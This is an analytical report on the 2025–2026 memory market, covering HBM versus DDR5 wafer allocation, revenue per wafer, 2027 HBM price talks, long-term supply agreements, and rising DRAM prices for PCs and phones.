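A DRAM line that makes HBM dies can switch to DDR5 dies on the same process with the next batch of wafers. In June, TrendForce's analysts expected makers to shift production between HBM and conventional DRAM depending on how negotiations over 2027 HBM prices turned out. Samsung said in February that its large DRAM capacity and existing cleanrooms would let it respond quickly to a surge in HBM demand, Asia Business Daily reported.

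The bonding machines used for stacking and most of the equipment for vertical connections have no use in ordinary DDR5 production, so a maker that has paid for them has a reason to keep using them. Wafers already in production will become HBM whatever happens to prices, and a maker that has promised HBM to a customer can't simply supply DDR5 instead. A fall in AI demand would therefore probably free wafers for DDR5 within months rather than weeks.

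### Competition for the newest processes

A wafer made on a newer process holds more bits, so conventional DRAM output falls more when manufacturers use their newest lines for HBM. Wafer counts don't measure this difference.

This has mattered most at Samsung, which makes its HBM4 on 1c, its newest DRAM process. In 2025, TrendForce cited a report that Samsung could raise its 1c capacity to about 60,000 wafers a month that year by expanding P4 and converting Line 17 at its Hwaseong site. By September 2026, HBM4 alone was using about 75,000 wafers a month, more than that entire projected capacity, so Samsung must have added more in the meantime. Samsung could have used the same wafers to make its most economical DDR5 and phone memory.

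SK hynix made the opposite choice, using its older 1b process for the HBM4 dies that M15X began producing. This keeps the newer 1c process, which SK hynix was first in the industry to develop, according to its prospectus, free for conventional DRAM. Micron also makes HBM4 on an older process, which its executive Sadana described as proven, according to TrendForce. Once Micron moves to 1-gamma for HBM4E in 2027, however, its HBM will compete directly with its best DDR5 for production capacity.

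### How much HBM an accelerator needs

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, about as much memory as the previous generation, so NVIDIA's demand for HBM is growing in 2026 mainly because it is selling more GPUs. Memory per chip is also growing at companies that design their own AI accelerators, such as Google with its TPUs. In June, TrendForce forecast that it would rise from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB in 2026.

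The memory dies for a Rubin-sized package cover roughly 15% of a wafer if none fail. If two-thirds of the silicon ends up in working stacks, one wafer is enough for about four GPUs. Samsung's 75,000 HBM4 wafers a month would then be enough for around 300,000 GPUs a month. This figure is only a rough indication of scale, because Samsung also sells HBM4 for other accelerators.

TrendForce expects the next version, Rubin Ultra, to have 384 GB per GPU in 2027, a third more than Rubin. Eight stacks of 48 GB would provide this capacity. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time* (2026) reports that Samsung can reach 48 GB with sixteen layers, up from 36 GB with today's twelve. If dies and yields stayed the same, a wafer would supply enough memory for only about three Rubin Ultra GPUs.

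CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says the 384 GB processor alone could consume up to 30% of memory production capacity. This looks like a misreading of TrendForce, which forecasts that all HBM combined will take 30% of the big makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2027. Sean reports that TrendForce expects NVIDIA to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027. If wafers are divided in the same proportion, all of NVIDIA's accelerators combined would use about 13% of the makers' DRAM wafers. In the same forecast, Google's share of HBM demand rises from 22% to 31%, which would raise its share of DRAM wafers from about 5% to about 9%.

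Recent reports also make the 384 GB figure less certain. Samsung and SK hynix planned to send NVIDIA more eight-layer HBM4 in the second half of 2026, and TrendForce now expects eight-layer stacks to overtake twelve-layer ones in the second half of 2027. An eight-layer stack of today's dies holds 24 GB, so a GPU with eight stacks would have 192 GB and would need sixteen to reach 384 GB. Either some accelerators will have less memory than the June forecast assumed, or their packages will need room for more stacks.

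Shorter stacks wouldn't necessarily return any wafers to DDR5, because while HBM is scarce, an accelerator maker that uses less of it per chip can build more chips. TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54% in 2027 and the capacity for packaging processors with HBM to grow by 83% by the end of that year, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month. Samsung's and SK hynix's combined capacity for vertical connections grows by only 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000. If these forecasts are right, memory is more likely than packaging to limit the number of accelerators in 2027, and buyers would take whatever HBM the new lines produce.

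If HBM's share of wafer input rises from 22% to 30% during 2027, the big makers will have to start 11% more DRAM wafers in total to keep the number used for conventional DRAM the same.

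## How do memory makers choose between HBM and conventional DRAM?

When its production lines are full, a memory maker compares what a wafer would earn as HBM with what it would earn as another product. HBM earned more per wafer until late 2025, but server DDR5 has earned more since early 2026. All three big makers have still kept adding HBM capacity, because contracts and customers commit them to HBM and because they expected much higher HBM prices for 2027.

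### Revenue per wafer

A wafer's revenue depends on how much working memory it yields and what that memory sells for:

revenue per wafer = working bits per wafer × price per bit

With a trade ratio of three, a wafer of HBM yields a third as many working bits as a wafer of DDR5. HBM therefore has to sell for three times the DDR5 price per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. At four times the price, an HBM wafer earns a third more than a DDR5 wafer, and at twice the price it earns a third less.

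| HBM price per bit, relative to DDR5 | HBM revenue per wafer, relative to DDR5 |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 167% |
| 4 times | 133% |
| 3 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| the same | 33% |

The break-even premium equals the trade ratio, so it differs between makers and between generations of HBM. If Samsung did raise its HBM4 yield from 60% to 80%, the premium it needs to break even fell by a quarter, for example from four times the DDR5 price to three times.

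HBM needs an even higher premium to earn the same profit, because stacking and testing add to its cost. Suppose a DDR5 wafer sells for $100 and costs $20 to make, while an HBM wafer costs $30 to make. (These numbers are illustrative, since makers don't publish their costs per wafer.) The HBM wafer then has to sell for $110 to earn the same $80 profit, which takes a price per bit 3.3 times that of DDR5. HBM's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be 73%, compared with 80% for DDR5. So a slightly lower margin on HBM doesn't prove that the maker would earn more by using the wafer for DDR5.

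A maker with idle lines can produce more of both HBM and conventional DRAM. When capacity is short, the comparison between the two also affects the prices that makers demand. According to a TrendForce report listed by GII Research, suppliers with restricted capacity base their prices on the value of a wafer.

### How DDR5 overtook HBM

HBM3E sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. In October 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that HBM made up only about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments but an estimated half or more of its operating profit. This is consistent with such a premium, since 20% of bits sold at four times the price of the rest would bring in half of the company's DRAM revenue.

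HBM buyers and makers usually set prices for a full year, while DDR5 contract prices change every quarter. NVIDIA opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) also attributes the low prices to the entry of a new supplier, presumably Samsung, which had struggled to meet NVIDIA's demand until then.

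From the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies bought far more server memory than suppliers had expected, and DDR5 prices rose quickly. If HBM starts at four times the price of DDR5 and its price stays fixed, DDR5 prices need to rise by only a third for both to earn the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce eventually projected that server DRAM contract prices would rise 43–48% in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone.

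TrendForce estimates that the 64 GB DDR5 RDIMM, a server memory module, overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026, as the firm had forecast in October 2025. This doesn't mean that every PC or phone memory chip had become more profitable than HBM.

The makers confirmed the reversal in March. TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026) quotes Micron's chief executive as saying that "non-HBM margins are currently higher than HBM." Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, put margins at around 60% for HBM and 80% for standard memory chips. With the costs in the example above, a 60% HBM margin gives a profit of $45 per wafer, a little over half the $80 from DDR5.

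Both men had a reason to stress how little HBM earned, because their companies were about to negotiate its price for 2027. Micron's accounts also suggest, though less strongly, that HBM is less profitable than conventional DRAM. In the quarter that ended in May, the unit that sells its HBM had a gross margin of 83%, compared with 87% for both its other data-centre unit and its phone and PC unit, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). The HBM unit also sells conventional DRAM to large cloud companies, so the margin on HBM alone was probably lower than 83%.

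The gap had grown by August, when the Korean outlet Bloter put HBM's profitability about 40 percentage points below that of DDR5, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). A rough calculation makes this plausible. In January, S&P Global (2026) published consensus estimates of average 2025 revenue from conventional DRAM: $0.36 per gigabit for Samsung and $0.40 for SK hynix (the source doesn't name the unit, but only gigabits fit). Across all DRAM, revenue per bit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Multiplying the 2025 averages by 4.5 gives roughly $1.60 to $1.80 per gigabit for conventional DRAM.

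TrendForce's average 2026 price for HBM is $1.74 per gigabit, about the same as for conventional DRAM, but a gigabit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area. If production costs make up 15% of the DDR5 price, the extra wafer area brings them to at least 45% of a similar HBM price, and stacking adds to that.

### Why the makers stayed in HBM

By the time DDR5 became more profitable, memory makers had already promised their HBM to customers. TrendForce reported that SK hynix had finished its 2026 HBM talks with key customers by 29 October 2025. In December, Micron told investors that it had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply.

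Leaving HBM could also have reduced their sales of DDR5, because an AI server needs both. According to the Korean outlet The Elec, Micron tries to supply all the memory that goes into an AI server rather than shift production to whichever product earns the most at the moment. A customer that can't get enough HBM may have to postpone the whole server, including the DDR5 purchase.

The makers had also bought their stacking equipment already. Switching to DDR5 wouldn't recover that money, so the equipment's purchase price shouldn't count when a maker decides what to produce from its next wafer. If $5 of the $30 in the example is for machines already bought, HBM needs a price only 3.15 times that of DDR5, instead of 3.3 times.

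Moving wafers from HBM back to DDR5 would lower the price that made DDR5 attractive, and each maker would earn less on the DDR5 it already sells. HBM takes up about 22% of the big makers' wafers, and converting all of them would give conventional DRAM 28% more wafers. Some of the profit on DDR5 therefore depends on wafers being used for HBM instead. The price drop matters less to a small maker than to Samsung, because a small maker can add output without lowering the price much.

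Finally, the makers expect HBM to keep growing. Micron forecasts that HBM demand will grow faster than conventional DRAM demand until at least 2028 (박, 2026, *내년 물량 75% 벌써 찼다"…마이크론이 본 '메모리 품귀'의 끝*). Market shares can also change quickly with a new generation of HBM. Counterpoint expects Samsung's share of HBM shipments to rise from 32% in 2026 to 40% in 2027, and SK hynix's to fall from 47% to 39% (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). A maker that cut back on HBM4 to sell more DDR5 would have left HBM4 orders to its rivals.

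The reversal had some effect. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that some suppliers were already moving capacity to DDR5, and the lower profits on HBM may have contributed to Samsung's delayed expansion. Suppliers also reopened some of the cheap 2026 contracts. In October, TrendForce had expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, but by December it expected HBM3E prices to rise slightly.

### The negotiations over 2027 prices

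Contract talks on HBM for 2027, mainly HBM4, began in the second quarter of 2026. Suppliers could now ask buyers to pay as much for HBM as the same wafers would earn as DDR5. By 9 June the talks had stalled over this price, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). Suppliers could credibly threaten to make less HBM, because there were only three of them and all three could earn more from DDR5.

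NVIDIA, the largest buyer, could also afford to pay more. Fubon Research estimated in August that NVIDIA could keep its gross margin at around 75–80% even if the HBM4 in its Rubin systems cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E, provided it raised its own prices. Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA was planning to charge over 15% more for servers from early 2027. In November, however, NVIDIA forecast that its margin would fall to 71–72% in its fourth quarter, which 이 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*, attributes to memory prices.

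Forecasts of the 2027 HBM price rose during the talks. In August, analysts cited by Bloter expected an increase of more than 50%, and the bank UBS expected 79%. By October, TrendForce was forecasting an average of $3.84 per gigabit for 2027, up 121% from $1.74 in 2026. At those averages, the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU would cost about $8,800, up from about $4,000.

Part of the increase comes from the move to newer generations. TrendForce forecast 2027 prices per gigabit of $2.30–2.50 for HBM3E, $3–5 for HBM4 and more than $5 for HBM4E. In November it raised the top of the HBM4 range to $5.50, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

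Reports disagree about what individual customers pay for HBM4. The investment bank Cantor talked to industry contacts at a trade show in August and concluded that SK hynix would charge NVIDIA $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, or $4 to $5 per gigabit. 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, contrasts this with rumours of a price in the mid-to-high $2 range for NVIDIA.

In October, however, 권 reported that SK hynix had reopened talks with some customers and raised the price of some HBM4 only to the low $3 range. An analyst at Eugene Investment put Samsung's contract prices between about $4 and the high $4s. Neither company has confirmed any of these prices. The reports could all be right if they refer to different customers or different stages of the talks, but it isn't safe to assume that SK hynix's largest customer pays $4.

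Micron announced on 30 September that it had sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices. On 28 October, SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said that the company had settled 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers and that the profit gap between HBM and conventional DRAM would narrow significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Micron also expects the gap to narrow.

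Neither company promised that the gap would close, and it probably won't. Based on the rough figures above, HBM at $3.84 per gigabit would cost 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as conventional DRAM did in the third quarter of 2026. With a trade ratio of three, an HBM wafer would then earn about 70–80% as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM, up from roughly a third in 2026.

The gap could also widen again during 2027 if the new HBM prices are fixed for the whole year, because TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that conventional DRAM will cost 19–51% more at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. But fixed HBM prices would help the makers if conventional DRAM prices fell. A fall of 20–30% would be enough to make HBM the better use of a wafer again.

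### Long-term agreements and prepayments

The makers have also used the shortage to get commitments that last well beyond 2027. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 of what it calls strategic customer agreements, with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine from the car industry. The agreements typically run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, though those with the car industry usually last three years. Together they cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume over the period.

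These take-or-pay agreements require the customer to pay for a fixed volume even if it no longer wants the memory. The largest ones generally also set a maximum and a minimum price. For existing products, the maximum is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron hasn't published the minimum, but says it would give a gross margin well above that of the best quarter in any past cycle. Newer products can cost more, and the two sides will negotiate those premiums later.

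Prices could still fall steeply before such a minimum took effect. Micron's gross margin was about 85% in the quarter before the announcement, so its costs were about 15% of revenue. If costs stay the same and the minimum guarantees a margin of, say, 65%, it would be about 43% of the current price.

Customers are providing $22 billion as security, with $18 billion in cash and, according to Fortune (2026), $4 billion in letters of credit. Fortune reports that Micron will return the cash, mostly in the second half of the term, but that customers who abandon their agreements lose it. At minimum volumes and prices, 14 of the 16 agreements guarantee about $100 billion in revenue over four and a half years. That is $22 billion a year, about a sixth of Micron's $133 billion revenue in its 2026 financial year (박, 2026). Micron's revenue could therefore still fall a long way, although it plans for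 such agreements to cover about half or more of its revenue.

Samsung's model, as the Korean newspaper EBN described it in March, leaves more of the price to the market. Customers pay in advance for volumes over three to five years, and prices follow the spot market when it moves outside a certain range. Samsung has said it wants to commit 60–70% of its capacity to long-term contracts. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that Samsung had completed agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and was close to completing five more.

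By July, SK hynix had completed ten agreements that also included customer deposits. That month, NVIDIA announced a multi-year deal with the company that could be worth up to $500 billion and also includes plans for data centres. Such contracts can also limit the maker's revenue. SK hynix's second-quarter revenue was 79.3 trillion won, below the 84 trillion analysts had expected. TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026) cites analysts who attributed the shortfall to the company's cautious price increases, particularly under long-term agreements.

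### Buyers without an agreement

Long-term agreements change which customers go without when memory runs short, though they don't reduce the total supply. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) gives 70% as the upper end of the range for the share committed. Suppose a maker has committed 70% of its output and production comes in 5% below plan. If it delivers everything it has promised, its other customers get about 17% less than planned. With only 20% committed, they would get about 6% less.

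Module assemblers are among the buyers at risk. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) cites Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, as saying that suppliers have tightened deliveries. Han expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 as more customers sign long-term agreements. By the end of September, Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output across ordinary orders and strategic agreements, and was mostly discussing 2028 with customers.

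Burke and colleagues argue that memory makers want to end the industry's cycle of shortage and glut, and that consumers will therefore no longer see the low prices that used to follow a shortage. They quote JP Morgan's view that the agreements "dramatically decrease the flexibility" of makers to supply chips for consumer goods. That view is convincing while the shortage lasts.

In a glut, the agreements could instead make prices fall faster for everyone else, because large customers would have to keep buying the amounts they agreed to and a maker with too much memory would have to sell the surplus to other buyers. Micron says the commitments give it more confidence to invest, and new factories would eventually help all buyers. But a maker with a guaranteed income has less reason to build more than its contracts require.

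High margins alone haven't brought consumers more memory. In the quarter that ended in May, Micron's phone and PC unit earned a higher gross margin than the unit that sells HBM, yet it shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the unit's margin reached 88% in the next quarter, when it was the only unit whose shipments fell. Some phone and PC makers may simply have bought less at these prices. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that makers send each wafer wherever it earns the most. They fit better with a policy of serving large data-centre customers first.

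## What has happened to the price and supply of ordinary DDR memory?

By autumn 2026, contract prices for conventional DRAM were more than five times what they had been a year earlier, and US shops were charging 4.6 times as much for a 32 GB kit of DDR5. Total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew by about 4% over the year, and HBM is still a small part of them, so the supply of conventional DRAM probably grew slightly too. But more of it now goes into servers, which leaves less for PCs and phones.

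### Contract prices since mid-2025

Contract prices for most DRAM products started to rise again in the second quarter of 2025, when PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies were all buying more, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share*. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that conventional DRAM prices rose by 45–50% in the fourth quarter, about twice as much as the company had forecast in October.

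Prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026, when they nearly doubled. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports an increase of 93–98%. TrendForce had first forecast 55–60% and then 90–95% (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*), so even its higher forecast was slightly too low.

The table multiplies the quarterly increases together, starting from a price of 100 in the third quarter of 2025.

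| Quarter | Change in contract price | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | starting point | 100 |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 145–150 |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 280–297 |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | 58–63% | 442–484 |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | 13–18% | 500–571 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 10–15% | 550–657 |

Some reported increases are much higher. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (东方财富网, October 2026) relays increases of about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth, which TrendForce had taken from other media. With those increases, contract prices would now be 8.5 to 9 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025.

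Revenue data fit the lower figures for price increases better. DRAM revenue rose by 59.5% in the second quarter. If all DRAM prices had risen by 80%, makers would have had to ship 11% fewer bits to earn that revenue, but Evertiq reports that shipments grew modestly. HBM prices changed little within the year, which explains part of the gap, though probably not all of it. The higher figures may describe particular products or customers.

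News reports often quote the price of a single PC chip, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip that holds 1 GB. Its average contract price was $27.50 in October 2026, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), up from $26 in September and $2.90 when the price series began in June 2016. It reached another record in November, but weak PC demand slowed the increase, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). (이데일리 counts eight monthly increases in a row up to November, while Rojas counts 19 up to October. They may treat a month without any change differently.)

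The newer DDR5 chip costs about the same per gigabyte. 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reports a contract price of about $52 in October, up $2 from September. The article calls it a 16 GB product, but a single chip at this price must be the common 16-gigabit type, which holds 2 GB.

### Why contract, spot and retail prices differ

These benchmark prices work out to more than $3 per gigabit, which is higher than what the average customer pays. The rough estimate for all conventional DRAM in the third quarter is $1.60 to $1.80. Long-term agreements would produce such a gap. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that the price ranges in these agreements kept some suppliers' server prices from rising as fast as the market. The benchmark is a better guide to what a PC maker pays for new supplies than to what Google or Amazon pays.

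Spot prices can fall while contract prices rise. In mid-November 2026, contract prices were still rising, but spot sellers were cutting prices to clear their stock and buyers were waiting for further cuts, according to 서 (2026) in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. DDR4 was the weakest. Many spot buyers make consumer products, whereas orders from cloud companies have been driving contract prices. A falling spot price is therefore a sign of weak consumer demand, and contract prices don't have to follow while data centres keep buying.

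Shop prices depend partly on when the seller bought the chips. Burke and colleagues tracked a sample of US product listings and found that average prices rose 363% for 32 GB DDR5 kits and 294% for 32 GB DDR4 kits in the year to September 2026. A 64 GB kit of DDR5-6000 rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, or $20 to $22 per gigabyte. At September's contract price, the DDR5 chips alone would have cost $25 per gigabyte.

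The kits on sale probably contained chips bought months earlier, and weak demand may have kept sellers from charging more. If so, shop prices could keep rising for a while after contract prices level off. The sample is also limited because listings show asking prices, which aren't always what people pay, and an average shifts when the cheapest products sell out.

Memory prices in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district were still rising in November. 佐藤 (2026) reports in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少* that a pair of 64 GB modules cost 550,000 yen and that only one pair of 16 GB modules still sold for under 60,000 yen. The 64 GB pair cost more than twice as much per gigabyte as the cheapest 16 GB pair, possibly because large modules need high-capacity chips, which server makers also want.

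### Who gets memory first

Memory makers supply cloud companies first, mainly because cloud companies accept higher prices than other customers. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that makers were prioritizing high-capacity server modules when they had additional memory to sell. Once the cloud companies had agreed to a price increase, PC and phone makers had to match it to keep their share of the supply.

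TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending grows by another 50%. These figures imply that spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, would fall by about 9%. That fall is hard to reconcile with the companies' plans for more data centres, so the 68% estimate is probably too high.

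Even cloud companies don't get all the memory they want. Memory makers have raised the share of smaller server modules to suit demand, but 蘇 reports that shortages of other components and limited packaging and testing capacity still restricted the supply of server memory in the fourth quarter.

Large PC and phone makers come next. They buy enough to agree on volumes in advance, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that memory makers were keeping to the volumes they had promised PC makers for 2026. PC makers have kept buying memory even as their notebook sales fall, because they expect to get less in 2027. Cailian Press (财联社) cites a forecast that the Korean memory makers' PC DRAM output will drop by more than 20% that year. Smaller phone brands are worse off than large ones. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described their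 supply as constrained in April and warned that memory makers might tighten it further in the second half of the year.

Module makers and the shops they supply are last in line for memory. Module makers had also agreed volumes for 2026, but the chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, expects the supply of DRAM chips to module makers to fall by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Apacer sells memory, so it benefits when customers fear a shortage, but it has also acted on the forecast by building up a stock of memory worth $383 million and raising another $124 million to secure supplies.

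A 70% fall in module makers' supply is compatible with the forecast 20% drop in PC DRAM if module makers absorb most of the cut. Suppose they received a quarter of all PC DRAM in 2026. Losing 70% of that share would reduce the total by 17.5%, so PC makers would lose very little.

Buyers have started to resist higher prices. In talks for the fourth quarter of 2026, some memory makers asked for increases of 15–20%, and 财联社 reports that customers objected and large deals stalled. Some companies in China and elsewhere are postponing purchases, according to 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). So far this has only slowed the price increases, because makers can use the capacity for servers instead.

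### The end of Crucial and the retirement of DDR4

Micron has stopped selling memory to consumers under its own brand, Crucial, which had sold memory modules and solid-state drives for nearly 30 years. It announced the closure in December 2025, with the last shipments to shops due in February 2026, and said that it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. Micron still sells DRAM to PC and phone makers, so consumers didn't lose all of the chips that had gone into Crucial products. But shops lost a supplier that made its own chips, and now depend more on companies like Apacer, which have to buy theirs.

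The big three are also cutting production of DDR4, the generation before DDR5. In mid-2025, DDR4 was still cheaper than DDR5, and I-Connect007 reports that a high share of DDR4 held down SK hynix's average price. By October 2026, the contract price of DDR4 was $27.50 per gigabyte, slightly more than the $26 for DDR5.

DDR4 can cost more than the newer DDR5 because many customers can't switch quickly. A circuit board designed for DDR4 doesn't work with DDR5, so a maker of televisions or network equipment has to pay the higher price or redesign the product. The owner of an older PC has to pay the higher price or replace the motherboard and usually the processor too. Adding memory to an old PC is therefore no longer a cheap way to avoid buying a new one.

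Taiwanese makers have increased DDR4 production as the large makers have cut theirs. Nanya shifted production to DDR4 and raised its operating margin from 6% to 39.1% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In July 2026, however, TrendForce expected the Taiwanese expansion to only partly offset the large makers' cuts. DDR4's weak spot price in November suggests that some buyers are unwilling or unable to pay more, even though supply is still shrinking.

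### Effects on PCs and phones

HP told investors in early 2026 that memory made up 35% of the cost of materials for its PCs, up from 15–18% in the previous quarter. If the cost of all other parts stayed the same, HP was paying 2.5 to 3 times as much for the memory in each PC, which raised the total cost of materials by 26–31%.

TrendForce's forecasts imply that contract prices have roughly doubled again since the first quarter. If HP's memory costs had doubled too, memory would now make up about half the cost of materials in the same PC. HP can keep the share lower by installing less memory or by using memory it bought at earlier prices.

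Device makers are selling fewer PCs, and the market researchers Gartner and IDC forecast declines of 10–11% for 2026. Memory prices are only part of the reason, because many companies had already replaced their PCs before Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall by another 9% in the fourth quarter after a 14% drop in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026). Cheap models are the most vulnerable because their makers earn little profit on them. Gartner expects laptops under $500 to become unprofitable within about two years.

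Burke and colleagues quote an IDC forecast that phone shipments will fall by 16.7% in 2026 while the average price rises by 27.6% to $581. Buyers would then spend about 6% more in total for a sixth fewer phones. A given phone wouldn't necessarily cost 27.6% more, because the average also rises when makers drop their cheapest models or when people who would have bought a cheap phone keep their old one.

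Other devices have also become more expensive. Apple raised the prices of most of its Macs and iPads. Microsoft raised the price of the 512 GB Xbox by $100 and the 1 TB model by $150 from August 2026. It explained that console memory and storage prices had risen more than 2.5-fold and that it expected them to double again by autumn 2027.

Memory for consumer devices remains hard to get despite falling device sales. Phone makers are producing fewer phones and need less DRAM, but 蘇 reports that memory makers keep moving capacity from phone memory to server memory, so phone memory was still scarce in the fourth quarter of 2026.

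## How much of the shortage is due to HBM?

HBM explains part of the shortage, but probably not most of the price rise since 2025. If the wafers used for HBM in 2026 had gone into conventional DRAM, conventional output would have been up to 28% higher. But HBM already used most of those wafers before prices surged, and its growth during 2026 reduced conventional DRAM output by only about 5%. Demand changed more, as AI data centres bought far more ordinary server memory than DRAM makers had expected. The makers had few new factories to supply it.

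Many accounts treat HBM as the main cause of the shortage. In *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, Jishnu and Ansari (2026) write that conventional DRAM is getting scarcer as manufacturers divert capacity to HBM. CSIS attributes the supply constraints to large cloud companies' demand for HBM.

### What if HBM's wafers had gone to conventional DRAM?

In TrendForce's forecast for 2026, conventional DRAM gets 78% of the wafers and supplies 91% of the bits. If total DRAM output is 100 units, each 1% of the wafers yields 91 ÷ 78 = 1.17 units of conventional DRAM. With all the wafers, conventional DRAM would supply about 117 units, or 28% more than 91. The bit shares cancel out, so the gain depends only on HBM's share of wafer input, w:

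gain in conventional DRAM = 1 ÷ (1 − w) − 1

The same formula gives 22% for the end of 2025 and 43% for the end of 2027.

In this calculation, AI accelerators go without the 9 units of HBM. If they used 9 units of conventional DRAM instead, other buyers would have 108 units, 18% more than they have now. About two-thirds of the 28% therefore comes from HBM needing more silicon per bit than conventional DRAM, and the rest comes from the accelerators using memory at all.

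The 28% is probably a little too high because it uses HBM's share at the end of the year. The average share for 2026 was closer to 20%, which gives a gain of 25%. If HBM takes only 330,000 of the industry's 2 million wafers a month, the low end of the earlier estimates, the gain is 20%. On the other hand, Samsung makes HBM4 on its newest process, so its HBM wafers would yield more DDR5 than an average wafer does.

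The calculation also assumes that the makers would have built the same factories without HBM. SK hynix might have built M15X later, or not at all, if it had only had DDR5 to sell.

### What changed during 2026

HBM's total use of wafers can't explain why prices rose so much within a year, because HBM was already using 18% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025. Conventional DRAM's share fell from 82% to 78% during 2026, which would have reduced the number of wafers it used by 5% if the total had stayed the same. But *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) puts the growth in total DRAM wafer starts at roughly 6–8% a year towards the end of 2026. At that rate, conventional DRAM used more wafers at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

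| Conventional DRAM | During 2026 | During 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wafer input | 82% → 78% | 78% → 70% |
| Change in wafers if the total stays the same | −5% | −10% |
| Change in wafers if the total grows by 6–8% | +1% to +3% | −5% to −3% |

Newer processes also put more bits on each wafer, so the supply of bits should have grown faster than the number of wafers. But according to Counterpoint, total bit shipments grew by only about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Because HBM's share rose slightly, conventional DRAM shipments grew by about 3%, which suggests that denser chips added little. The makers may have been selling from stock in 2025, which would have raised that year's shipments above production. Bajarin's growth rate also refers to the end of 2026, and wafers started then become finished memory months later.

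HBM will take more wafers from conventional DRAM in 2027. If total wafer input grows by 6–8% again, conventional DRAM will lose 3–5% of its wafers. Denser chips could make up for that. Micron's newest process fits 30% more bits into the same area, so converting about one in six lines to a process with a similar gain would offset a 5% loss.

Bajarin's estimate of HBM's effect is much larger. He writes that moving another 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month to HBM removes the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000 wafers of conventional DRAM. This misapplies the trade ratio of three, which means that a wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5. Each wafer moved to HBM displaces only one wafer of DDR5, so the loss is 5–6% of the industry's 2 million wafers a month, about the same as in the table.

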